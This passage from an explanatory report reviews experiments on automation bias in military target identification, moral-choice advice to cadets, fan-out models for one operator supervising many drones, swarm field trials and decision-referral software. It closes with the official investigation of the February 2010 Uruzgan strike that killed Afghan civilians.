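Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, which is about what guessing would produce with two possible answers. A participant who can't do the task can't check the advice either, even when every feature she needs is on the screen, and on average she loses no accuracy by following the adviser. A difference remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five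 practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. However, people who start with more right answers can lose more of them to bad advice, so the cadets' low rate is not just a result of how the researchers counted.

Knowledge of AI doesn't explain the gap well. In the new data, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets scored 0.41 on the AI background index against the public's 0.25, and Kahn and colleagues place them further along the Dunning-Kruger curve, towards good calibration. But the curve fitted to the earlier survey peaks at almost exactly 0.41, so the cadets should have been among the most reliant. This comparison is loose because the researchers changed the weights in the index.

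The groups differ in other ways too. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The civilians came from nine countries, and 43% of them were men, compared with 72% of the cadets. The cadets took part through a course and earned a small bonus mark, which may have made them pay more attention than an online panel does.

The design also can't detect errors of omission. Every participant looked at every aircraft before hearing any advice, so nobody could miss one because the software had failed to flag it. Missing an unflagged target may be the more common mistake for a drone operator who looks closely only at what target recognition has marked.

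### Advice on moral choices

Two groups of researchers have tested cadets on decisions about whether an attack is worth the risk. Unlike identifying an aircraft, these decisions often have no right answer.

In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators. They saw a grid with 100 groups of ten allied soldiers and, in two-thirds of the trials, one enemy. If the cadet left the enemy alone, five allies would die. An attack would kill the enemy but could also kill 10, 20 or 30 allies, with a probability between 10% and 50% depending on how close they were. If 20 allies faced a 40% risk, the expected loss from attacking was eight, so holding fire would lose fewer allies on average. If ten faced a 30% risk, the expected loss was three, so attacking would lose fewer.

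The cadets worked with three levels of help: a basic visual aid, that aid plus a scale showing the risk to allies, and the aid with a yes-or-no recommendation. The level of help made no significant difference to how often they attacked. Across all trials, they chose the option with the lower expected loss 94.1% of the time with the basic aid, 92.6% with the risk scale and 95.8% with the recommendation. Only the difference between the scale and the recommendation was significant. Salatino and colleagues conclude that the system influenced the cadets' choices, but these figures don't show that the recommendation led to better choices than the basic aid.

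The cadets did feel less responsible. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 84 with the basic aid to 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation.

Salatino and colleagues also indirectly measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of causing something through one's own action. People tend to perceive the delay between a voluntary action and its result as shorter than it was, an effect psychologists call intentional binding. The cadets estimated the delay between their key press and a tone, and their estimates didn't change with the level of help. They reported feeling less responsible, but this measure showed no change in their sense of agency.

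A follow-up, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), gave cadets a similar drone task and varied how the AI behaved. The AI's behaviour affected their decisions, and they again reported less responsibility when they worked with it. This drop in reported responsibility is better supported than the results of the indirect measure, which showed a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult trials, whereas the 2023 experiment had found weaker binding in such trials.

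Most experiments last under an hour, but in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked with an adviser for three months in command-and-control simulations. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' on a five-point scale, with total deaths ranging from four to six million. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians.

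After this advice, 48% of the cadets changed their choice, and the proportions were almost identical for the robot (20 of 41) and the human (10 of 21). The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians but losing more soldiers. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice, 28 changed it again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original choice. No group answered the question three times without advice, so some of these changes may have come from being asked again.

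Kahn and colleagues claim to provide "the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population". Read broadly, that claim is too strong, because Salatino's and Tossell's teams had already tested how machine advice affects military cadets. Earlier researchers had also studied decision aids in military scenarios. Salatino and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment by Rovira and others. Horowitz and Kahn cite Cummings's 2004 work on decision aids for time-critical tasks, but note that such research mostly dealt with aviation or used small samples.

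A narrower version of the claim is better supported. Of these three experiments, only the one at West Point could measure how often military people follow plainly wrong advice. The Belgian system of 2023 always recommended the option with the lower expected loss, so following it was never an error by that experiment's standard, and Tossell's dilemma had no correct answer.

### Why the rates range from 4% to 67%

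| Group | What the researchers counted | Could participants check the advice? | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, online | Identifications changed when the robot disagreed | Only against memory | 67% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, laboratory | The same | Only against memory | 58% |
| Tossell and colleagues, cadets | Moral choices changed after the first advice | No correct answer | 48% |
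| Horowitz and Kahn, public | Answers changed after any advice | In the easier rounds | 23% |
| Kahn and colleagues, public | Wrong AI advice followed, out of all AI advice in easier rounds | Yes | 9.0% |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | The same | Yes | 3.9% |

The 67% and 3.9% in this table can't be used to compare civilians and soldiers directly, because they have different denominators. Holbrook and colleagues divided by the trials in which the robot disagreed with the participant, while Kahn and colleagues divided by all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right or the participant already agreed with it.

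The studies' results are much closer when measured the same way. Holbrook's participants changed their answer in about 30% of all trials in the laboratory and 35% online, including trials in which the robot agreed with them. Horowitz and Kahn's figure, calculated the same way, is 23%. Kahn and colleagues report an equivalent figure of 14% for the cadets in their summary table, although elsewhere they give rates about half as high for both the cadets and the public. Based on the summary table, the cadets switched roughly half as often as Holbrook's participants, and the matched public, at 23%, fell in between.

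Part of the remaining gap probably comes from whether people could check the advice. In the easier aircraft rounds, a participant who doubted the adviser could compare the wings and tail with the guide. In the drone simulation, the symbol had disappeared, so participants had to rely on their memory of an image they had seen for less than a second. A real operator can look again if the video is clear and the vehicle is standing still, but not if the link is failing.

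Time pressure is a weaker explanation. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time to decide, yet they switched more than participants in the aircraft survey, who had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft. In that survey, the harder rounds raised switching on AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, but they combined less time with more hidden features, so it is unclear which mattered.

Holbrook's participants gave way to the machine most of the time, even though they saw pictures of children and of the devastation after a drone strike and said they took the task seriously. High stakes might still make people more cautious about trusting a machine, and Horowitz and Kahn cite research on algorithm aversion that points that way. No experiment can reproduce what it is like to know that the people on the screen are real. The pictures may also have made participants a little more careful,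 but the study had no version with trivial stakes to test this.

Whether an adviser is a machine or a person may matter less than having an adviser at all. West Point cadets changed their decisions 6.5% of the time after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the cadets in Tossell's study were swayed equally by a robot and a person. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be an ordinary tendency to take advice.

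All the target experiments also used advice that was right only half the time, so their results are hard to apply to the more accurate systems an army would choose to buy. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen her software identify 500 vehicles correctly may check the next one less carefully than a volunteer in her tenth round with unfamiliar software. The low rate among the cadets therefore can't be assumed to hold for officers who have used a reliable system for a year.

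### What reduces misplaced trust

Telling operators how well a system has been tested is the easiest remedy, since it takes them no extra time during an attack. In the nine-country survey of the public, describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points, and people who distrusted AI in general mostly ignored the description. The cadets responded more strongly. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser, human or AI, was well tested and 4.6% of the time when it was still in testing.

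Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, and in real life it would be sensible to pay attention to test results. But in the experiment, the advisers with the better description were no more accurate than the others. The cadets trusted the description, which can be wrong or based on tests in conditions unlike the operator's. A misleading description would do more harm among people like the cadets than among people who ignore it.

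Training could plausibly reduce errors, but the evidence is indirect. Neither the nine-country survey nor the West Point study randomly assigned people to take a course on AI or go without one, so neither shows how much a given number of hours would reduce errors. If a little knowledge of AI increases reliance on it and further knowledge reduces it, as the Dunning-Kruger curve suggests, a short briefing could leave a wary recruit more reliant than either no training or a longer course would. Practice at the task itself may help more, because people who could identify aircraft on their own relied less on the adviser.

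Designers can also have the system present information without a recommendation. In Rovira and colleagues' experiment, as Salatino and colleagues describe it, participants using highly reliable but imperfect systems made fewer correct decisions when the system recommended a decision than when it only supplied information. But without a recommendation, operators lose its benefit in cases where it would have been right. In the Belgian experiment, cadets with the risk scale made slightly worse choices than those with the recommendation, which was always sound in that task. Overall response time did not differ between the two kinds of help.

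A related idea is to have the system show the operator why it labelled a vehicle as a target. But explanations that are too simple or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI, according to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that Kahn and colleagues cite. The designs that worked best in that review got people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

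Some designs force that engagement, for example by making people think for a while before the advice appears, or by showing the advice only if they ask for it. In an experiment by Buçinca and others, cited by Holbrook and colleagues, such measures reduced overreliance on AI among people planning healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that the same measures might help with life-and-death decisions, but this has not yet been shown.

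There is already some reason for caution about forced thinking. Holbrook's participants went through a mild form of it, since they had to commit to an answer and rate their confidence before they heard from the robot, and most of them still deferred to it. Committing first gives a person an independent opinion, but to find out whether that opinion is better than the machine's, she needs new evidence, such as a second camera angle or a report from someone nearer the target.

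Gathering new evidence takes time. Even a ten-second check on each of the 68 alerts in the earlier example would add more than 11 minutes to the reviewer's work, and some of the vehicles would have moved by then.

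## Experiments on one person controlling many vehicles

An operator who runs several vehicles at once has even less time for such checks. Armies want one operator to run several because that would take fewer people. The Predator and Shadow drones of the 2000s each needed a crew of two, and *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes an American effort to have one operator control several drones instead. Civil rules in the United States are more cautious and don't allow one person to fly more than one small drone at a time without a waiver (*GURU*, 2026).

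Fan-out, the number of vehicles one person controls, ranged from one to more than 100 in the experiments, mostly because "control" can mean anything from flying an aircraft to naming an area for software to search.

### Calculating fan-out

The basic formula, which researchers first developed for ground robots, needs two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up. While she leaves one vehicle alone, she can attend to NT/IT others, and adding the first vehicle gives the total. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, state it as

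FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If a drone can search for ten minutes before it needs a new instruction, and the operator takes one minute to work out and send that instruction, fan-out is 10/1 + 1, or 11 drones.

Each drone takes one minute of this operator's time out of every 11, so 11 drones would keep her constantly busy. Researchers call the share of time an operator is busy her utilization. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once utilization passed 70%. To stay below that level, she could control at most seven drones.

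The formula also assumes that she notices every problem at once and that no two drones ever need her together. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting times. A vehicle may wait in a queue while she deals with another one (WTQ), or wait because she has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed that it needs her (WTSA). It also waits while she reorients herself, decides what to do and sends the command (WTI), but that delay is already part of interaction time. Their revised formula is

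WT = ΣWTQ + ΣWTSA

FO = NT / (IT(WTI) + WT) + 1

The notation IT(WTI) shows that interaction time includes this last delay, and doesn't mean multiplication. If each drone in the example waits 30 seconds in a queue and another 90 seconds before the operator notices it, WT is two minutes. Fan-out becomes 10/(1 + 2) + 1, or about 4.3, so she can control four drones instead of 11.

Waiting times also grow faster than the workload. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average job length, where u is the fraction of time the operator is busy. If jobs average one minute, a drone waits an average of one minute when the operator is busy 50% of the time, 2 minutes 20 seconds at 70%, and nine minutes at 90%.

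A queueing time measured with four drones can't be used in the revised formula for 11, because more drones make longer queues. The formula also counts a drone's wait as though it used up the operator's time, even though she may be spending that time usefully on another drone. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not as a prediction.

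### Four aircraft and twelve operators

Cummings and Mitchell took their waiting times from an experiment with 12 people, nine of whom were serving officers or in officer training. None had flown drones operationally. Each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft flew planned routes by themselves, while the operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened, armed and fired the weapons, and answered questions from a simulated superior. Each operator completed a quiet session with seven events that required a new plan and a busy session with 13.

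The participants used four versions of a planning display, with three people assigned to each. One version was a table of times and targets, and another showed the same information as a timeline. A third, more active version also highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. The most automated version armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

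Most of the waiting time, 63% in the quiet session and 72% in the busy one, occurred because operators hadn't noticed a problem. Typically an operator forgot to fire at a target and left the aircraft circling, or let an aircraft fly into a threat area.

In the busy session, including waiting times cut predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The reduction was smallest with the most automated version, whose users had to deal only with exceptions. Their aircraft still had to wait for someone to notice that a plan needed changing.

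Operators did badly with the display that recommended ways to avoid busy periods. They fixated on perfecting the schedule, partly because following one recommendation sometimes created a new conflict elsewhere. Meanwhile, they lost track of the aircraft, and long queues formed late in the session. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that these operators weren't effectively controlling even their four aircraft.

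Only three people used each display, so one slow participant could shift a result substantially. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time to fit a strike into half an hour. The experiment is decent evidence that unnoticed problems can matter more than queues, but the 36% and 67% figures are rough.

### Approving an action or vetoing it

Researchers call the in-the-loop arrangement management by consent, and the on-the-loop arrangement, in which the operator has only a veto, management by exception.

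Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared the two in simulations with up to four aircraft. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues' summary, consent appeared to give the best situation awareness ratings and performance scores, and the most trust. Trust in unreliable automation fell as the number of aircraft rose, but trust improved when people took an active part in planning.

Management by consent requires the operator to approve every action, which can overwhelm her when she controls many vehicles. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite other work in which management by exception improved the scheduling and execution of tasks for several aircraft. They still consider it dangerous in combat, where the situation is uncertain and an operator may fail to stop a wrong action. Which approach performs better probably depends on how busy the operator is and how often the software is wrong.

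An operator who must approve each action may still not look at it carefully. In a study by Dunlap, described in the same review, operators supervised four, six or eight unmanned combat aircraft. Software proposed targets and routes, and operators could accept a proposal, reject it or submit another. The proposals were usually right, so operators got used to accepting them automatically, and they hit more non-targets at higher levels of automation.

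The review also collected the largest number of vehicles that one operator controlled effectively in each study.

| Simulated vehicles | Who chose the route | Who decided on mission actions | Most vehicles per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small surveillance aircraft, no aids | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| The same aircraft with an autopilot | Software, with consent | Operator | 2 |
| Aircraft in the experiments of Ruff and others | Software, with consent or a veto | Software, with consent | 4 |
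| Dunlap's combat aircraft | Software, with consent | Software, with consent | 4 |
| Combat aircraft attacking air defences | Software, with consent | Operator chose from options or approved a proposal | 5 |
| Munitions that search a wide area | Software alone | Software, with consent or a veto | 8 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Software alone | Software, with consent | 12 |

Software did the basic flying in all of these studies. One operator could control more vehicles when it also handled navigation, but the rows of the table aren't strictly comparable. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues rated the level of automation afterwards, using studies designed for other purposes, and most of those studies relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable. The missiles at the bottom of the table fly one way at high speed, so the operator can do little except give them a goal. Controlling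 twelve of them may be less work than controlling four aircraft that loiter, search and return.

An operator may do better with fewer vehicles than the most she can handle. One model in the review measured performance by combining fuel use, missed targets and delays caused by the operator. It predicted the best performance with two to four combat aircraft and significantly worse performance beyond about five.

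### Giving tasks to a group

An operator can direct each vehicle separately, or give a group of vehicles a task and let software decide which one does it. Cummings, How and colleagues tested the second arrangement in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (2011), using two simulated search aircraft, an unmanned boat and an armed aircraft.

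The vehicles divided the tasks among themselves by auction. Each one bid according to how much a task would improve its own plan, and the highest bidder took it. The operator decided which tasks belonged in the plan, marked areas to search and labelled what the vehicles found. The software occasionally suggested a better schedule, which the operator could accept, change or ignore.

The researchers compared people who worked with the planner to an "obedient" operator, who accepted every schedule and never added a search. The people changed about 30% of the planner's schedules, covered up to 30% more area and found up to 50% more targets. The software could calculate search paths only a short way ahead, so the operators helped by sending vehicles to distant places that nobody had searched. They made no difference to the number of hostile targets destroyed, because fixed rules determined what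 happened after an operator labelled a target as hostile. The researchers also detected no benefit in tracking, which the software already did well.

The 50% gain applies to unusually cooperative operators. Of 31 participants, the analysis kept the nine who reviewed the schedules when prompted, as the instructions required. The other 22 performed significantly worse. The data for the obedient operator came from one person who repeated the task 27 times. The nine also played more video games than average and had no military experience. Participants with military experience had negative attitudes to unmanned vehicles, so an army couldn't count on the same gain from its current operators.

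Cummings, How and colleagues argue that task-based control greatly reduces workload. The logic is sound, since the operator specifies one search instead of four routes, but their experiment didn't measure the reduction because nobody in it directed the vehicles one at a time. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) reduces the input further by using AI models to turn a single instruction in ordinary language into a reconnaissance mission for up to five drones. Its 255 missions were simulations without human participants, so the effect on operators is untested.

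### Too much work and too little

The auction software could produce an improved schedule about every ten seconds. Earlier research had found that frequent prompts could raise workload and hurt performance, so Cummings, How and colleagues limited prompts to one every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Among the nine cooperative operators, utilization, a measure of busy time, averaged 44% and didn't differ significantly between the three rates. But these operators searched less area and found fewer targets with prompts every 30 seconds than with prompts every 120 seconds. The overall effect of the prompting rate wasn't significant, so this is only weak evidence that interruptions may do harm that utilization doesn't measure.

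Workload also depends on what the operator was doing a moment earlier. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of four to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload. When the swarm shrank by two drones, participants tended to find the task as hard as or harder than at a constant size, as if some of the earlier strain remained. When it grew by two or four, they found the task no harder than at a constant size, and sometimes easier.

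When the number changed by eight or more, these effects disappeared, and accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers add drones gradually and use large changes to "shock" operators out of leftover strain. The advice about shocks is safe only for reductions, because large increases made people less accurate. The evidence is also weak, because the paper gives averages without significance tests and the participants only watched. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could often flag a lost drone automatically.

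Most drone missions give operators too little to do. Psychologists often describe the relation between arousal and performance as an upside-down U. This relation, known as the Yerkes-Dodson law, predicts that people do worst when they are overloaded or have almost nothing to do. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) tested the effect of having little to do. At MIT, Hart slowed down the auction-based simulation and had 30 people run it for four hours, three at a time in a mock control room.

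The mission required participants to be busy for 1.87% of the time, or about four and a half minutes, but they were busy for 11.4%, or about 27 minutes. They created the extra work themselves by requesting new schedules, adding searches and editing the labels on targets. Hart takes this to mean that people crave at least a moderate workload. She also expected participants who got more prompts to be busier overall. They weren't, but the comparison was weak because the required work differed by less than one percentage point between the groups.

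Even with the extra work, participants had little to do for hours. Video recordings showed that they were distracted for 44% of the time, mostly by phones, email, homework and books. They gave the screen their full attention for 34% of the time and divided their attention for the remaining 22%, for example by eating while they watched. Full attention declined as the hours passed. The experiment took place in a laboratory, where participants knew they were being filmed and that the best performer could win a $250 gift card.

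Hart's participants did both better and worse than people in an earlier, busier experiment, and their scores varied too much to confirm or reject the upside-down U. Those who paid more attention scored higher. Those who kept busier found and destroyed targets better, but their interference made the software worse at tracking. Giving bored operators more to do therefore isn't a complete remedy, because some of their actions will be unhelpful.

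The same person may not suit both busy and dull missions. Video game experience was associated with good cooperation in the ten-minute sessions of Cummings, How and colleagues, but in Hart's four-hour mission gamers were worse at destroying hostile targets. The most dangerous mission for an operator may be one that changes from dull to busy. An operator who has been reading a book for an hour is poorly prepared to notice that two aircraft need attention, and in the 2008 experiment unnoticed problems caused the most delay.

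### Adding a second operator

None of these experiments added a second operator to a fleet. Hart put three people in a room, but each ran a separate mission. The queueing model gives a rough idea of how a second operator would affect waiting times. Suppose one operator is busy 70% of the time with jobs that average one minute, so that drones wait 2 minutes 20 seconds on average. If a second operator joins and either can take the next drone in the queue, the average wait falls to about eight seconds. If the number of drones also doubles, so that both operators are busy 70% of the time, the average wait is still only about a minute.

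That saving applies to queues, but a second operator reduces the time that problems go unnoticed only if she is watching, and each operator may assume that the other has seen a problem. Whoever takes over a drone must also work out what it has been doing. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't measure this reorientation separately because their software recorded where people clicked, not when they understood the situation.

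A swarm with one operator often needs several other people too, so counting only the operator would underestimate the staff required. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a team that worked with a swarm of aerial and ground robots. An operator turned the mission plan into instructions for the swarm, and a "swarm health engineer" monitored the network and investigated faults. A commander followed the mission without directing the robots, and two other roles covered operations and support in the field.

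### Field trials with swarms

That team was part of OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OFFSET planned for swarms of up to 250 aerial drones and ground robots in cities. According to engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024), the robots gathered information among tall buildings that interfered with radio and satellite links.

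The best evidence on the people controlling the vehicles comes from Adams, Hamell and Walker's *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). Their team's swarm commander ran missions at a US Army urban training site during the programme's final exercise. An algorithm estimated the commander's overall workload from five components. The estimate often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander completed the missions.

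Press reports make overload seem less serious. IEEE Spectrum reports that controllers were overloaded only 3% of the time in a particularly demanding experiment lasting several days. Both accounts can be true if the overloads were frequent and short, and Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams as saying that they lasted "just for a few minutes at a time". Over a four-hour mission, 3% is about seven minutes. How much those minutes matter depends on when they occur. Workload tends to peak when several things happen at once, which may be when the commander has the most to decide.

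The commander also belonged to the team that built the system, and probably knew it better than a soldier with ordinary training would. Crossing the threshold means that an algorithm estimated the workload was too high, but it doesn't show whether the commander made a mistake. The trial is good evidence that one person can keep more than 100 robots moving through an outdoor mission in difficult heat and wind. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* presents the result as encouraging for delivery drones, which is reasonable.

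Another DARPA programme, CODE, had one mission commander supervise several cooperating aircraft. *GURU* reports that some CODE trials ran without communications or satellite navigation. While communications are down, the commander can't approve or stop an attack.

### Whether operators had to judge targets

Most tasks in these experiments involved movement, scheduling and search. The simulation of attacks on air defences had "rules of engagement", but they required only that an aircraft be above the right target at the right time. In Crandall and Cummings (2007), *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, participants sent simulated robots into a maze to collect objects. They had to find an American city on a map instead of identifying an object on video.

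The experiment by Cummings, How and colleagues came closest to a real decision about a target. Operators labelled each target as hostile, friendly or unknown, and approved the launch of weapons. But permission to fire came by chat from a simulated command centre. The researchers scored area covered, targets found, targets destroyed and how much of the time operators were busy, but not how often an operator mislabelled a friendly target. The OFFSET results cover the commander's workload and whether the missions succeeded. None of these studies measured whether an operator with many vehicles can still recognise a surrendering soldier, or weigh the expected harm to civilians against the value of an attack.

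Judgments of that kind would lower fan-out sharply because they lengthen interaction time, so a person who can direct 100 robots on a search may be able to supervise only two that are looking for something to attack. Suppose each drone in the earlier example finds a possible target every ten minutes, and the operator needs five minutes to judge it in addition to the usual minute for instructions. Fan-out falls from 11 to 10/6 + 1, or about 2.7, if drones never wait for the operator. With the same two minutes of waiting as before, it is 2.25.

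An army can further raise fan-out, the number of vehicles one operator can control, by letting her decide faster. Crandall and Cummings warn that interaction time is a flawed measure because short interactions count as efficient even when they aren't. An operator who approves every target in five seconds has a very high fan-out. Dunlap's operators, who accepted proposals automatically, would have scored as efficient even though they hit the wrong things.

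### Choosing what reaches the operator

When an operator can't attend to everything, software can choose what she sees. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (*Scaled Autonomy*, 2019) trained a program on an operator's choices about which robot to help when there were only a few. When there were more robots than the operator could watch, the program picked the one she would probably have chosen. In a study with 12 participants, this helped people with a simulated navigation task. This method addresses the problem of vehicles that wait unnoticed, but the program could also learn to overlook what the operator overlooks.

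Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, work out which decisions software should hand over. Their software looks at a batch of objects and estimates the probability p that each one is hostile. It then calculates what it can expect to save by referring an object to an operator who has w cases to deal with:

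R(p, w) = expected cost if the software decides − expected cost if the operator decides

The operator makes more mistakes as w rises, so each referral makes the others less valuable. For each possible w, the software picks the objects with the highest R, and then it chooses the w with the lowest total cost.

In their experiment, the penalty was 12 points for missing a hostile object and 8 for wrongly calling an object hostile. An operator who followed the instructions perfectly would recognise 87% of hostile objects and wrongly label 4.6% of the others as hostile. If the software estimates a 40% chance that an object is hostile, its expected penalty is 4.8 points with either label, while that operator's is about 0.8, so referring the object to the operator saves about four points. At 95%, the software's expected penalty is 0.4 points and the operator's is 1.5, so the software labels the object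 itself.

Kaza and colleagues tested the method on 14 people who classified objects on a simulated radar screen in two-minute rounds. The total penalty for mistakes was significantly lower when the software chose which of 30 objects to refer to them than when it referred seven without considering which were doubtful. In separate computer simulations, a version that always referred the same number of objects, but chose them carefully, did almost as well as the full method. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing which objects to refer, and little from adjusting how many.

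The error rates may understate how often overloaded operators make mistakes. Kaza and colleagues excluded anyone who finished less than 55% of the tasks. This removed ten of the 28 people in the experiment that measured how errors rise with load, possibly including some of those who coped worst. The software also relied on average error rates and couldn't detect whether a particular operator was tired.

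A more serious problem for weapons is that the operator never sees the objects that the software classifies with the highest confidence. If it gives a 95% probability that a tractor under a camouflage net is an armoured vehicle, it won't refer the tractor to anyone. The ICRC holds that humans must judge the lawfulness of every attack, which would also rule out leaving such a case to the software. An army could still use the method to choose which images an analyst studies first, as long as someone judges each target before an attack.

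## Official investigations of mistaken strikes, friendly fire and crashes

Having someone judge each target before an attack does not always prevent mistakes. Some of the most detailed official investigations concern strikes in which many people watched the same target for hours and still misjudged it.

### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team and about 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, to look for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio calls were summoning insurgents to attack the force. To the north, the crew of an American gunship spotted vehicles driving towards the village. Nearly four hours later, American helicopters destroyed three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians. Village elders named 23 dead, while US investigators counted 15 or 16.

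Major General Timothy McHale led the investigation, which produced a file of about 2,000 pages. Cloud, Moore and Welsh published the radio and cockpit conversations in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011). *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) analyses those conversations, and *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, by the geographer Derek Gregory in Geographical Imaginations, presents them alongside McHale's interviews.

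The ground commander could not see the vehicles. He relied on his air controller, a soldier beside him who spoke by radio to a Predator drone crew in Nevada. Image analysts in Florida watched the drone's video but could not speak to the controller. According to HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, one analyst watched the screen while another typed conclusions, which colleagues sent to the crew's intelligence coordinator by text chat. Headquarters at Kandahar and Bagram also had the video.

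Nobody had seen a weapon when the controller first called the vehicles "bad" and said his side would have to work on getting enough evidence to attack. Under the rules of engagement, he needed evidence of "hostile intent", meaning a threat of imminent force. Under an American definition from 2005, "imminent" did not necessarily mean immediate. In practice, the crew looked for weapons, men of fighting age and tactical movement. The pilot reported "definite tactical movement" two minutes after he began watching.

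From then on, the crew took almost everything they saw as support for what they already believed. When they couldn't find weapons, the pilot said the men were hiding them under their clothes. At 05:36 the analysts reported a child, and soon afterwards a second. The sensor operator swore and doubted it. The pilot asked why the analysts were so quick to report children but not rifles. The pilot also told the controller there were two "possible" children, although the analysts' messages, as McHale's team later heard them read out, did not include that word. When the passengers stopped for the dawn prayer, the crew took it as a sign that they were Taliban. They were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted, and were travelling together in the dark for safety.

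Shortly before 07:00, two American jets flew over and the vehicles turned west, away from the troops. The crew and the controller wondered whether the vehicles were "flanking", or circling to attack from another side. When McHale's team later asked the controller whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the strike, he said it could have "travelled north".

The lead analyst disagreed at the time with the theory that the vehicles were flanking the troops. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that McHale was surprised that she was a civilian contractor. At about 07:10 she sent a message that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then another that they were too far from the troops to be flanking them. The coordinator replied that the jets had frightened the people in the vehicles, and the pilot never passed her view to the controller. He told McHale's team that he had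 made the most "conservative" call, meaning the one that kept American troops safest, but one of the investigators, a former brigade commander, had always taken the word to mean not firing.

At 07:38 the pilot reported 21 men, no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether the two were teenagers or toddlers, and within two minutes the crew had decided they were adolescents. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

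At Kandahar, the officer on night duty had been in the post for three weeks and did not wake his superiors. His daytime replacement fetched a military lawyer, who saw no hostile intent in the video and thought that anyone who looked like a child on such a poor picture must be quite young. The staff decided to have other helicopters stop and search the vehicles. Meanwhile, the colonel in charge at Bagram, who had not looked at a map, pressed Kandahar for a strike because he thought the vehicles were still approaching Khod.

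The ground commander did not know about the plan to stop and search. He was directing house searches in which his men had detained 70 people. He had received new reports of insurgents gathering, women and children leaving nearby villages, and gunfire to the south. He concluded that the enemy was surrounding him and cleared two helicopters to attack. He said he told Kandahar first, but the log that McHale's team received ended at 06:50, and Kandahar's duty officer said he would have stopped the strike if he had known.

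The helicopter crews had a different misunderstanding. The commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but the request that reached them described troops already in a fight. The crews fired at 08:46 and stopped when they saw brightly coloured clothing.

By one investigator's figures, the three vehicles were about 5.5 km from Khod when the gunship crew first saw them and 15 km away when the helicopters fired. The commander, an air-support officer at Kandahar and one of the helicopter pilots all applied the word "imminent" to the vehicles, but their estimates of how soon the vehicles could reach the commander differed. The commander thought 15 to 20 minutes, the officer 35 to 45 minutes, and the pilot about three hours.

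McHale blamed the drone crew for "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting and the command posts for failing to analyse the information they had. The command posts also took 12 hours to report likely civilian casualties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO forces, reprimanded four officers and admonished two of lower rank, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). He left the drone crew to an Air Force inquiry. The US Air Force (2010) responded with a statement attributing the failures to both ground and air units.

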